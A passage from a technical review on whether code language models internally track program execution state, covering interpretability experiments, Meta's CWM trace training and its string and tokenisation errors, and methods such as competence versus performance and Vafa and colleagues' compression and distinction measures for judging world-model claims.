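The answer became ready in 67% of the loops and 55% of the unrolled programs. Once the answer was ready, the model still gave a wrong output at similar rates, 47% for loops and 49% for unrolled programs. The answer also became available at a similar depth in both forms, with an average difference of about one layer in 28 across all 16 models. The two forms therefore differ mainly in the step from availability to readiness.

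The model can also give the correct output for a program that never passes the readiness test, perhaps because the model still has to refer back to the code. Counting these cases, it got about 42% of the loops and 35% of the unrolled programs right.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also found that unrolling lowered most scores, even in their first version, where 8 of 12 fell. But for Qwen2.5-Coder at the same size, the score fell by two points on LiveCodeBench and rose by two on CRUXEval. Their edit also leaves most of the loop in place and adds an extra condition, so the two studies don't test quite the same thing.

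The advantage for loops is surprising if the model tracks state line by line. The unrolled program has a separate line for each update, so the model could store the new values in the hidden states of that line and use them for the next. In the loop, the update appears only once, so the model has to work out the repetitions some other way. However, the loop gives the number of rounds as a numeral, while the unrolled program requires the model to count identical lines. The numeral would help a model that uses a shortcut. For instance, `a` in the example grows by 1 every two rounds, so four rounds take it from 3 to 5. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

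### Copying part of the loop run into the unrolled run

Chen and colleagues then looked for the part of the model that favours the loop. Each layer has an *attention* part, which collects information from other tokens, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the hidden state:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

This makes it possible to measure how much each part of the model raises the logit of the correct digit. The comparison used 107 pairs in which each update changes two variables, as in the example above. The two runs were very similar through layer 21. From layer 22 on, the correct digit's logit grew increasingly higher in the loop run than in the other, and the gap reached 2.76 at layer 26. The late feed-forward parts widened this gap, while attention narrowed it.

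To test whether these parts matter, they copied the parts' outputs from the loop run into the unrolled run. They used 70 pairs in which the unrolled program had produced a wrong answer. The logit gap is the amount by which the correct digit scores higher in the loop run.

| What they copied | Logit gap closed | Wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward outputs, layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
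| Feed-forward output, layer 26 only | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output, layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output, layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

Closing most of the gap corrected fewer than a fifth of the outputs because the model picks the digit with the highest logit. The first intervention raised the correct digit's logit by 0.87, which would more than double its odds if the other logits stayed the same, but the output is still wrong if another digit's logit remains higher.

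The unrelated program is a useful control, but it was tested only at layer 26, so its result should be compared with the single-layer figure of 59.8%, not with 82.6%. About half of the single-layer effect remained when the copied output came from the unrelated program.

The experiment shows that late feed-forward parts account for much of the loop's advantage in this model, but not why. The loop run may already have computed the correct digit by layer 25, in which case copying its output into the unrolled run would supply that digit without repairing the computation that went wrong there.

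The finding may not apply to other models either. In a related analysis, Chen and colleagues studied runs in which the correct digit had been ready but another digit overtook it in the late layers. The cause was more often attention in the Qwen2.5 base models and the feed-forward part in the Llama and DeepSeek models.

### Answers that are lost and answers that never become usable

Longer calculations and deeper chains of function calls both make programs harder, but the model tends to fail at a different point in each. The calculations had two to four arithmetic steps. The function-call programs passed a value through one to three functions that call one another, each of which could change it. The next table gives the approximate share of programs with each outcome for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In the function-call rows, the share of lost answers comes from subtracting the share of correct outputs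 from the share of programs that reached readiness.

| Program | Ready, correct output | Ready, then lost | Never ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arithmetic steps | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Four arithmetic steps | 13% | 48% | 40% |
| One function call | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Three nested calls | 3% | 37% | 60% |

With more arithmetic, the answer became ready nearly as often as before, but later layers replaced it much more often. Chen and colleagues contrast this with function calls, where the answer became ready much less often. That contrast holds, but deeper calls also doubled the share of answers that were lost after becoming ready. Among programs with three nested calls where the answer did become ready, more than nine in ten ended with a wrong output.

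Some of these lost answers may have been right only by chance. An answer counts as ready if both tests are correct at a single layer, and with ten digits and 28 layers, a model whose prediction keeps changing between layers will sometimes hit the right digit. When Chen and colleagues required three correct layers in a row, about a quarter of the programs that had counted as ready no longer did, but lost answers remained common.

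They also tried to bring the lost answers back. They took the hidden state from the layer where the answer became ready and mixed it into the same run two layers later:

h(new) = 0.7 · h(later) + 0.3 · h(earlier)

On average, this corrected 48% of the wrong outputs. It also made some correct outputs wrong, with only 60% to 96% of the originally correct outputs staying correct, depending on the kind of program. In other cases, the answer had been available but never ready, and the late layers had not converged on an answer. For these, the researchers mixed the hidden state from when the answer became available into one of the last few layers, which corrected 22% to 38% of the cases.

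So a model can give a wrong output even when it contains correct information that it is able to use. The practical value is limited, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to choose which hidden state to bring back. A further control would be to mix in an earlier state that favours a different digit. If the output followed that digit just as readily, the method could push the model towards many answers, and its success with the correct one would be less impressive.

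### The final answer and the state of the run

The programs are short and artificial, with at most four rounds in a loop. Chen and colleagues intervened only on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Single-digit answers make the layers easy to compare, but most real outputs take several tokens. In a small trial with 200 programs and two-digit answers, availability still came before readiness for the first digit. The second digit depended on whether the model had got the first one right.

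Both measures concern only the program's final answer, which is a more important limit for the question of world models. In the example, they test only for the 5 that the function returns, not for the values of `a` and `b` after each update. A model could therefore reach readiness by tracking every value or by using a shortcut based on the number of rounds.

The unrolled programs would suit a more direct test because each update has its own line. Researchers could train probes to read `a` and `b` at the end of every line, then change one of the stored values and see whether the later values and the output change to match. If changing `b` from 4 to 7 after the first update made the model answer 8 instead of 5, that would be good evidence that the model used the stored values to compute the result.

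## A model trained to write out program state

Researchers can use a probe to look for execution state inside a model that wasn't trained to show it. They can also train a model to write the state out as text, which anyone can check. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Code World Model (*CWM*) was the first openly released language model with large-scale training of this kind. When CWM makes a mistake, its output shows whether it had updated the variables correctly up to that point, which makes its mistakes easier to interpret than those of other models.

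### How CWM traces a program

In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on 5 trillion more, 30% of which came from execution traces and records of coding agents at work. The traces came from over 120 million Python functions, from contest solutions and from the tests of real software projects. The idea of having a model write out program state goes back at least to 2021, when Nye and colleagues found that models predicted a function's output better if they wrote out the intermediate states first.

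A trace alternates between the values of the variables and the line that is about to run. Take this function with the inputs 2 and 3:

```python
def f(a, b):
    a = a + b
    return a * b
```

CWM's trace of the run contains the following information:

| Event | Variables before the line runs | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | `a` is 2, `b` is 3 | `def f(a, b):` |
| Next line | both unchanged | `a = a + b` |
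| Next line | `a` is 5, `b` unchanged | `return a * b` |
| Return | – | `return a * b`, with the value 15 |

In the real format, special markers separate the parts, and two dots stand for an unchanged value. The model generates the lines of code as well as the values, so it has to predict which line runs next and what that line does.

On CRUXEval, an average of 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the lines in a trace were exactly right. The final output was right less often, for 88.0% of the programs, because one early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

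### Written state and internal state

In the example, `a` becomes 5, a number that appears in neither the input nor the output. CWM writes it down, so its simulation of the program is *explicit*. An *implicit* simulation would keep the 5 in the hidden states. Writing the value down makes the task easier, because the model can read the 5 back from its own text and only has to work out one line at a time.

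Everything that happens within a line still has to happen in the hidden states. One CRUXEval program contains this line:

```python
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
```

In the text "hosu", the letter "o" is at position 1, and a third of the length, rounded down, is also 1, so the result is 0. CWM wrote 1, and its trace ended with "osu" instead of "hosu". When it reasoned in ordinary language, it broke the line into parts and got the right answer. On another program, which inserts items into a list during a loop, its trace was right but its reasoning in ordinary language was wrong.

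Copet and colleagues compared four ways of answering CRUXEval's output questions:

| What CWM writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the output, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| Only the output, after an ordinary prompt | 66.6% |
| The full trace | 87.7% |
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3% |

Within the trace format, leaving out the intermediate states lowered the score by almost 30 points. CWM can evidently do much more when it writes those states out than when it relies on its hidden states alone. Elsewhere, Copet and colleagues report 83.4% for CWM without its reasoning mode and don't explain the difference from 66.6%. The prompt behind the higher score may have allowed some written steps. Reasoning in ordinary language scored highest but took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a full trace.

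In an experiment with smaller, 8-billion-parameter models, adding traces to the training data raised the CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Copet and colleagues don't say whether these models wrote out steps, so it is unclear whether the training improved what they could do internally.

Beck and colleagues trained models to skip steps. They call these models *neural debuggers*, after the tools programmers use to pause a program and look at its variables. When a user asks the model to jump to a line, it gives the variables' values there without writing out the states in between, so it simulates those steps implicitly. Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands, including jumps. But many jumps may cover only a line or two, so this accuracy doesn't measure how much of a program the model can run internally.

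### Strings cause most of the errors

Rahmani analysed CWM's mistakes. In his test, the model traced 85.0% of the CRUXEval programs to the right output and 14.2% to a wrong one. For the remaining 0.8% (six programs), the trace exceeded the token limit.

Writing everything down makes traces long, because each round of a loop adds several lines. A trace can also be too long because the model made a mistake. Rahmani attributes one overlong trace to an infinite loop that keeps growing a list, but the program loops over a copy of the list, so it stops, and CRUXEval lists its output. CWM probably kept tracing the loop after it had ended.

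Strings (pieces of text) make up 46% of the benchmark's outputs but 73% of CWM's wrong answers. That works out to CWM getting about 22% of the string outputs wrong and 7% of the others. A similar pattern appeared on 723 questions based on HumanEval, where strings were 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers, though CWM got only 32 questions wrong in total.

Programs that return strings might simply be harder, so Rahmani built programs with a fixed structure. He nested simple functions inside one another, which gives several steps of computation without branches in the main program. Here is one with three steps, with clearer function names:

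```python
alternate_case(alternate_case(insert_separator("qgjucy", "-")))
```

The inner function puts hyphens between the letters, and the outer one alternates the characters between lower case and upper case. All the letters fall on lower-case turns, so the result is "q-g-j-u-c-y".

With five nested functions, CWM got all ten programs right in each of seven categories: true/false values, operations on bits, arithmetic, single characters, lists, sets and dictionaries. On strings, it got 75% right with two functions and 25% with five. Rahmani had kept only string functions that CWM handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If each of five steps had that chance of success, CWM would get 0.953⁵, or about 79%, of the programs right rather than 25%.

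Rahmani concludes that the model is limited mainly by how it represents strings, not by nesting. The claim about nesting is well supported. The claim about strings is less so, because the two groups of programs differ in more than data type. Many of the non-string functions are very easy, such as reversing a truth value or adding a 0 to a list. Some of the string functions change every letter or repeat the whole text, so later steps have more characters to process.

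CWM had no trouble with single characters, which Python also stores as strings, so the difficulty must come from longer strings. Running the same operations on `"abc"` and on the list `["a", "b", "c"]` would be a fairer comparison.

### How tokenisation can hide a separator

CWM uses the Llama 3 tokeniser, which has 128,000 ordinary tokens and often combines several characters into one token. The model receives each token as a number. The same characters can end up in different tokens depending on the characters around them.

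One CRUXEval program splits a text at every occurrence of a separator:

```python
"a-.-.b".rsplit("-.", maxsplit=2)
# returns ['a', '', 'b']
```

The separator `-.` occurs twice in a row, with nothing between the two occurrences, so the middle item is empty. The tokeniser divides the two pieces of text like this:

| Text | Tokens and their numbers |
|---|---|
| `-.` | `-.` (14863) |
| `a-.-.b` | `a` (64), `-` (12), `.-` (12898), `.` (13), `b` (65) |

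Token 14863 doesn't appear in the second row. A person sees the separator twice, but the model would have to know how the tokens are spelled and join their characters. CWM answered `['a', '-', 'b']`. It also made the opposite mistake when it found the text " B ", with a space on each side, inside " BaB ".

Tokenisation makes such tasks harder but not impossible. When CWM reasons in ordinary language, it uses the same tokeniser but gets 94.3% of CRUXEval right. Even if all its errors were on strings, it would still get about 88% of the strings right, compared with 78% in Rahmani's traces. Reasoning lets it spell out a text character by character, which the trace format doesn't allow.

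Rahmani tried something similar by rewriting the programs CWM had failed on. He put parts of complicated expressions on their own lines and turned some string searches into loops over single characters. This raised the CRUXEval score from 85.0% to 90.4%. Since he changed only those programs, the score couldn't fall, and some of the new successes may have been luck. For the nested string functions, the gain was only 3 to 5 points.

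Some errors may also occur because CWM has learned the wrong behaviour for a Python method. In one case, `rstrip` should have removed the last character of "XQuery 2.2", but CWM left it in place. Tokenisation could also explain this error.

### Following 128 reassignments

To test long runs without strings, Rahmani used programs that only move numbers between variables. Each program gives five variables whole-number values and then reassigns all of them again and again, with lines such as this:

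```python
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d
```

Python reads all the values on the right before it changes anything, so each line is a *permutation*, a rearrangement of the existing values. The model must give the final value of every variable after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 such lines. Each line is easy, but a mistake in one usually makes the final answer wrong.

CWM's accuracy fell to zero at 64 lines. Rahmani looked at the traces and found that CWM typically went wrong when it wrote the next line of code. This shortened example has three variables, and the values are in the order `a`, `b`, `c`:

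| Line in the program | Correct values | Line CWM wrote | CWM's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a, b, c = 6, 6, 8` | 6, 6, 8 | the same | 6, 6, 8 |
| `a, b, c = b, c, a` | 6, 8, 6 | the same | 6, 8, 6 |
| `a, b, c = b, a, c` | 8, 6, 6 | `a, b, c = c, a, b` | 6, 6, 8 |

The last line CWM wrote isn't in the program, but the values it gave are the ones that line would produce. CWM therefore updated the state correctly for the wrong command.

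Rahmani then supplied the correct line at every step, a technique called *teacher forcing*, and had CWM predict only the values. Its accuracy was still about 90% after 128 lines. He concludes that the failures come mostly from writing the wrong command rather than from updating the state incorrectly.

The 90% is more impressive if CWM had to continue from its own values, because it then made only about one error in 1,200 updates (0.9992 to the power of 128 is roughly 0.9). But Rahmani writes in his blog post that he also inserted the correct values after each line. In that case, CWM never had to carry the state further than one step, and a 90% score on the last step would mean that one update in ten was wrong. Inserting the values would also have removed any errors in the state, so the comparison alone couldn't show which kind of error caused the collapse. The wrong commands in the traces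 would then be better evidence of the cause.

Copying also may not be separate from state tracking, because execution state includes the current position in the program. A model that copies the wrong one of 128 similar lines may have lost track of that position. The invented line in the example is a different kind of mistake, since it doesn't appear anywhere in the program.

GPT-5 also got worse quickly as the programs became longer. It had to reply with only the final values, and Rahmani doesn't report GPT-5's reasoning setting, so its results can't be compared directly with CWM's written traces.

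### Predicting the behaviour of real software

*Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (Bogomolov and Zharov, 2026) tested 12 models on much larger programs. The researchers took 435 cases from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in 12 Python projects, and ran the projects' tests before and after each bug was fixed. Each model received the test file and up to 500,000 characters of relevant code. It had to predict whether the test would pass, how much memory and time it would need, and which functions and lines would use the most of each.

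Bogomolov and Zharov call a world model implicit if a language model learns it from general code, and explicit if it comes from special training like CWM's. They classify world models by how the model learned them, while the distinction above is about where the model keeps the state, so a model with an "implicit" world model in their sense may still write out its steps.

The table gives some of the results for predicting failed tests. Precision is the share of predicted failures that were real, recall is the share of real failures that the model predicted, and F1 combines the two.

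| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.842 | 0.735 | 0.987 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.604 | 0.495 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.497 | 0.395 | 0.669 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.486 | 0.345 | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.393 | 0.270 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.378 | 0.235 | 0.959 |
| CWM | 0.316 | 0.210 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.833 |

Most models predicted far too few failures. Judging by the recall figures, about 200 of the 435 cases were failures. If so, a model that predicted failure every time would have an F1 of about 0.63, higher than the score of every model except GPT-5.5. The low scores therefore mostly reflect a strong bias toward predicting that tests pass. Bogomolov and Zharov suggest, citing CodeCrash, that the models follow what the code's wording implies instead of its structure.

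GPT-5.4 made the smallest errors in estimating memory and time, but its estimates were still typically off by a factor of almost four. CWM's were off by a factor of about 10 for memory and 65 for time. The time figure is inflated because CWM predicted 0 milliseconds in 247 cases and wrote that it couldn't calculate the time exactly. Time and memory also depend on the computer and the libraries, so a model could track every variable correctly and still estimate them badly.

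Only about 5% of the lines that CWM named as the slowest had run at all, even though it predicted 96.5% of the executed lines in CRUXEval. But to name the slowest lines, it had to give file names and line numbers, whereas its traces quote the text of each line.

### Why tracing skill didn't carry over

CWM could not write out a trace in this test because the prompt asked for a fixed set of fields, with two to four sentences for the reasoning. A complete trace would rarely have fit anyway. A step takes about 23 tokens on CRUXEval, so CWM's 131,000-token window holds fewer than 6,000 steps, and the code in the prompt already fills much of it. Copet and colleagues had also cut the traces of real projects into separate functions for training.

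Bogomolov and Zharov don't report reasoning settings for any of the models, and the few sentences in the answer don't show how much a model reasoned beforehand. GPT-5 Mini beat both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at predicting failures, possibly because their default settings differ. Different defaults may also explain GPT-5 Nano's lead over GPT-5.2 on CRUXEval's new inputs. The study shows that CWM's training didn't help much under these conditions, but its results can't be used to rank how well the models understand software.

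Copet and colleagues' results also suggest that the benefit of trace training is narrow. In the experiment with smaller models, training on traces raised the CRUXEval score by 29 points but barely changed the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, which went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding the records of coding agents then raised that share to 22.1%. The improvement in bug fixing therefore came from the agent records and not the traces, although Rahmani describes CWM's type of training as a substantial gain for software engineering. CWM was also no better than the similarly sized Qwen3 32B at judging whether a program ever stops, with both scoring about 94% in reasoning mode.

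### CWM as a check on robustness tests

CWM writes out program state and usually updates it correctly, but several of the edits used in robustness tests could still make it look like a pattern matcher.

CWM gets the input `a-.-.b` wrong. If a researcher had made that input by changing `a-.b`, and CWM got the original right, the failure would look like a sign of memorisation, even though the cause might only be that the tokeniser divides the new text differently. Renaming a variable also changes the tokens, but this matters less because the program never has to process the individual characters of a variable's name. Reporting results separately for strings, lists and numbers would help, since a drop in accuracy only on strings would suggest that the text encoding is the cause.

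Unrolled loops contain nearly identical lines, like those in the permutation programs, which give a model more chances to copy the wrong one. Dead code adds lines that a trace must skip. If CWM lost accuracy under such edits, its traces would show whether the first mistake was in a line of code or in a value.

Even a written trace doesn't prove that a model followed the program. In one demonstration, Copet and colleagues gave CWM some assertions about a function but not the function itself, and it still wrote a trace, with plausible lines of code that added two numbers. They think CWM may have learned to do this from training traces that left out the code of outside libraries. The same behavior might partly explain the invented commands in the permutation test, although Rahmani doesn't examine this. Using traces as evidence therefore requires comparing their lines of code with the program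 as well as checking the values.

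## What changes in accuracy can and cannot show

Researchers often measure how much accuracy a model loses when they change a program, then draw a conclusion about what happens inside the model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for instance, concluded from their swapped function names that models lack a deeper understanding of Python. Written out in full, this kind of argument runs as follows:

1. A model that tracks execution state gives the right answer however the program is written.
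2. This model gave fewer right answers after the program's text changed.
3. Therefore, this model doesn't track execution state.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but premise 1 is false as stated, because a model has to do more than track state to get an answer right.

### What else has to go right

Premise 1 becomes plausible only with several added assumptions. Earlier experiments give reasons to doubt each of them.

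| Subject | Added assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model takes the task as the researcher meant it | GPT-5.2 recognised far more crashes once the prompt mentioned exceptions |
| Effort | The model reasons enough before it answers | GPT-5.2 probably answered directly by default |
| Memory | The model can keep every value and rule in use | Most models lost accuracy when C\* used unfamiliar symbols |
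| Length | The edit adds no steps or text that invite mistakes | Unrolled loops and dead code make programs longer |
| Text encoding | The new text is as easy to process as the old | CWM failed on a separator that its tokeniser had split up |

Effort matters partly because a transformer performs a limited amount of computation for each token, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers. It can carry out an unlimited number of steps if it writes down intermediate results, but not if it answers immediately. A model that fails on long programs when answering directly may still track short ones.

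A longer run can by itself cause a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a model tracks state and gets each step right 99% of the time. It would complete a 10-step run correctly about 90% of the time and a 30-step run about 74% of the time. An edit that lengthens the run from 10 steps to 30 would therefore lower its accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

A drop in accuracy on new inputs may measure only how much memorised answers had raised the original score. A model can also compute the right answer internally and lose it in later layers, as Chen and colleagues found.

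Even if every assumption holds, the conclusion is too broad, because the failures say little about how the model reached its correct answers.

### Competence and performance

A system can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge being tested or because something else prevents it from showing that knowledge. Psychologists face the same problem when they study infants and animals, and they address it by distinguishing *competence*, what a subject knows, from *performance*, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines.

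Babies, for example, may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them objects that appeared to float, the babies stared at these longer than at supported objects, as if surprised, because they had expected unsupported objects to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract wasn't the whole explanation.

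Firestone recommends three ways of making comparisons fairer, and they carry over to code quite easily:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of an image classifier, and the altered images that then fooled it also tended to fool people. A coding agent that can run programs should likewise lose that tool if the comparison is with someone reading code.
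- **Give people the machine's limits.** People who had to choose from a classifier's own labels for strange patterns agreed with it more often than chance. Programmers could similarly have to predict an output at once, without notes.
- **Adapt the task to each.** For CWM, this could mean using lists of letters instead of strings.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters tracked people and things in natural stories better than human readers did. In an earlier study, text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed to track objects described as moving between boxes. The artificial box task may therefore have hidden an ability that models already had. But stories may also contain more clues to the answer, and the two studies tested different models.

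The distinction can be used to excuse any failure, because someone can always suggest another obstacle. It is useful only if someone names the obstacle, removes it and tests again. Spiess and colleagues did this by adding exceptions to the prompt, and showed that most of GPT-5.2's failures on crashing programs were failures of performance.

### Programmers and misleading names

People who can trace code also make mistakes when its names mislead them. In the 2017 paper *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from popular libraries. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while others first saw single letters such as `a` and `b` and got the real names later.

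One method, `replaceChars`, replaces individual characters. To replace "ab" with "xy", it turns every "a" into "x" and every "b" into "y", so "a cab" becomes "x cxy". Two of the four developers who saw the names from the start thought it replaced the whole string "ab", which would give "a cxy". They read the parameter names, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, as a search string and its replacement. Every developer who first saw single letters in place of the names got the method right.

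Something similar happened with `abbreviateMiddle`, where a variable called `targetSting` (a misspelling of "string") held a number. Of the developers who saw the original names, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Everyone who first saw letters in place of the names succeeded, because they had to study the code before any names could mislead them.

In an experiment with very small groups, developers took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand a method that reverses part of a list when it had its original names, and 7 to 19 minutes when they started with letters as names. In a larger experiment, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found errors in a program's meaning about 14% faster with descriptive names. They were no faster at finding syntax errors, which don't require a deep understanding of the code. *Meaningful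 identifier names* (2017), by contrast, reports no significant effect of variable names on people's ability to modify code.

The developers misled by `replaceChars` are a counterexample to premise 1. They could surely trace a short method, but they inferred what it did from its names and didn't check that inference carefully enough. A model that makes a similar mistake may be able to track state but not have done so on that occasion.

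### Why a human baseline matters

Lam and colleagues found that false comments lowered models' scores by about 13 points. If experienced programmers lost 15 points on the same questions, the result would hardly distinguish the models from people who can trace code, but if they lost only one, it would look much more like a weakness of the models. Without that comparison, readers have to guess how much a competent person would lose, and they may guess too low. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for this bias of scoring other systems against an inflated idea of human competence.

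Xu and colleagues' game experiment shows how a human baseline helps. When the rules contradicted common sense, people's success rate fell by 14 points and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 49. The human result makes it much less likely that Gemini's larger drop occurred simply because the contradictory levels were harder for everyone.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that claims about an algorithm's success depend on rigorous comparisons with people. In such a comparison on code, the time people are given would matter a lot. Avidan and Feitelson's developers sometimes spent more than 15 minutes on one method and could use pen and paper, which is closer to a model's reasoning mode than to direct answering.

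### How much a drop should change one's mind

A drop can still count as evidence without proving anything. Its strength depends on how likely it would be under each explanation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose state tracking and pattern matching seem equally likely before a test. A large drop has a probability of 0.3 if the model tracks state and 0.9 if it matches patterns. After a drop, Bayes' rule gives

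P(tracking | drop) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

The chance of state tracking falls from 50% to 25%. Now suppose that the edit also makes the program longer and the prompt is ambiguous, so even a model that tracks state has a 0.6 probability of a large drop:

P(tracking | drop) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

The same drop in accuracy is now much weaker evidence. Better controls, such as a fixed reasoning effort or neutral text of equal length, strengthen the evidence by making other causes of the drop less likely.

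The same method applies when accuracy doesn't drop. The last row of the table is for a mild edit, such as renaming the variables, after which many pattern matchers would still answer correctly.

| Chance of a drop if the model tracks state | Chance of a drop if it matches patterns | Chance of tracking after a drop | Chance of tracking after no drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% | 80% |
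| 0.3 | 0.4 | 43% | 54% |

Staying accurate after a demanding edit is stronger evidence for state tracking than a drop in accuracy is against it. Neither result provides much evidence when the edit is mild.

Several drops in accuracy count as separate evidence only if they have separate causes. With the probabilities in the first row, two independent drops would lower the chance that the model tracks state to 10%. But if both drops occurred because the model answered directly in both tests, the second adds almost no evidence.

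Researchers could replace some of these guesses with measurements by testing the same edits on a system known to track state, such as CWM when its traces match the programs. The drop in its accuracy would suggest how much an edit can lower a state tracker's accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that a model either tracks state or matches patterns, while real models probably do some of each.

### Why robustness doesn't prove a world model

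A language model whose answers stay correct does not necessarily have a world model, because other mechanisms could produce the same answers. Block's 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an extreme case.

Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. The machine always responds sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

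For output prediction, the equivalent is a table that lists the output of every program on every input. It would pass every test of invariance and sensitivity without tracking any state.

The obvious objection is that the table would be too large. For a single function, it would need an entry for each of the million lists of three whole numbers from 0 to 99, and for each of the 10²⁰ lists of ten such numbers. Block discusses an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument is about what "intelligence" means.

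That reply is less useful for real models, which have limited storage. If a model gives correct answers for programs and inputs that a researcher invented after its training, a complete table can't be the explanation. But this argument relies on the model's size, which is a fact about its internals, as well as on its answers. Block makes a similar point against defining intelligence as sensible behaviour without an explosion in the resources required.

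Storage limits also don't rule out shortcuts. Block mentions a more practical machine that combines a fairly small table with "a bag of tricks". A model could similarly have a quick method for each of hundreds of common idioms and fail only when a program looked like an idiom but did something else. So robustness is good evidence only to the extent that the tests include such programs.

### Same state, same future

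A stronger test compares how a model treats different histories. For example, if all that matters about a string of zeros and ones is whether the number of ones so far is even, then 0110 and 00 lead to the same state, because whatever follows will have the same effect on both. This property, called *parity*, is the usual textbook example, and *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the idea to study language models.

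Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this principle into two measures. Let q(s) be the state that a history s leads to, and L(s) the set of continuations that the model considers possible after s. A model with the right states should meet two conditions:

- **Compression:** if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂).
- **Distinction:** if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), then L(s₁) and L(s₂) differ in the same places as the true continuations do.

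A test that checks only a model's next step can miss serious errors. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking which are full, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They tested the measures on transformers trained from scratch to give taxi directions in Manhattan. The training data contained only starting points, destinations and sequences of turns, not a map. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes calculated after adding some noise to the distances, and a third on random walks. The table gives the results as percentages. The last column gives the results when every turn had a 10% chance of a forced detour.

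| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 8 |
| Noisy shortest | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

All three networks did very well on the older tests, including the probe. But the two trained on shortest routes usually behaved differently at the same place depending on how they had reached it, and their directions failed after detours. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's directions, it contained impossible streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain why the network's map was so inaccurate.

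The compression score is strict because a single extra continuation makes a pair of histories fail. That may be why the random-walk network scored only 50% but handled the detours perfectly. A low score means the network's states aren't exactly right, but they may still be good enough for the task.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats, but its compression score was 21%. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

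### Later versions of the test

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network uses the right states when it learns something new. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The forces it predicted followed a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples. A comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities found Newton's law.

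The result is good evidence that predicting a sequence doesn't require the deeper theory behind it, but weaker evidence that the network had no useful model of the orbits. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the original task gave the network little reason to represent the planet's mass, which the force law needs. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) continues this research by studying how a transformer's built-in biases affect the world models it learns.

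Other recent work tests whether a network correctly predicts its own next internal state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that learn simple physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They call a world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Different states of the world must have different internal representations, and

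f̂(z(t), a(t)) = z(t+1)

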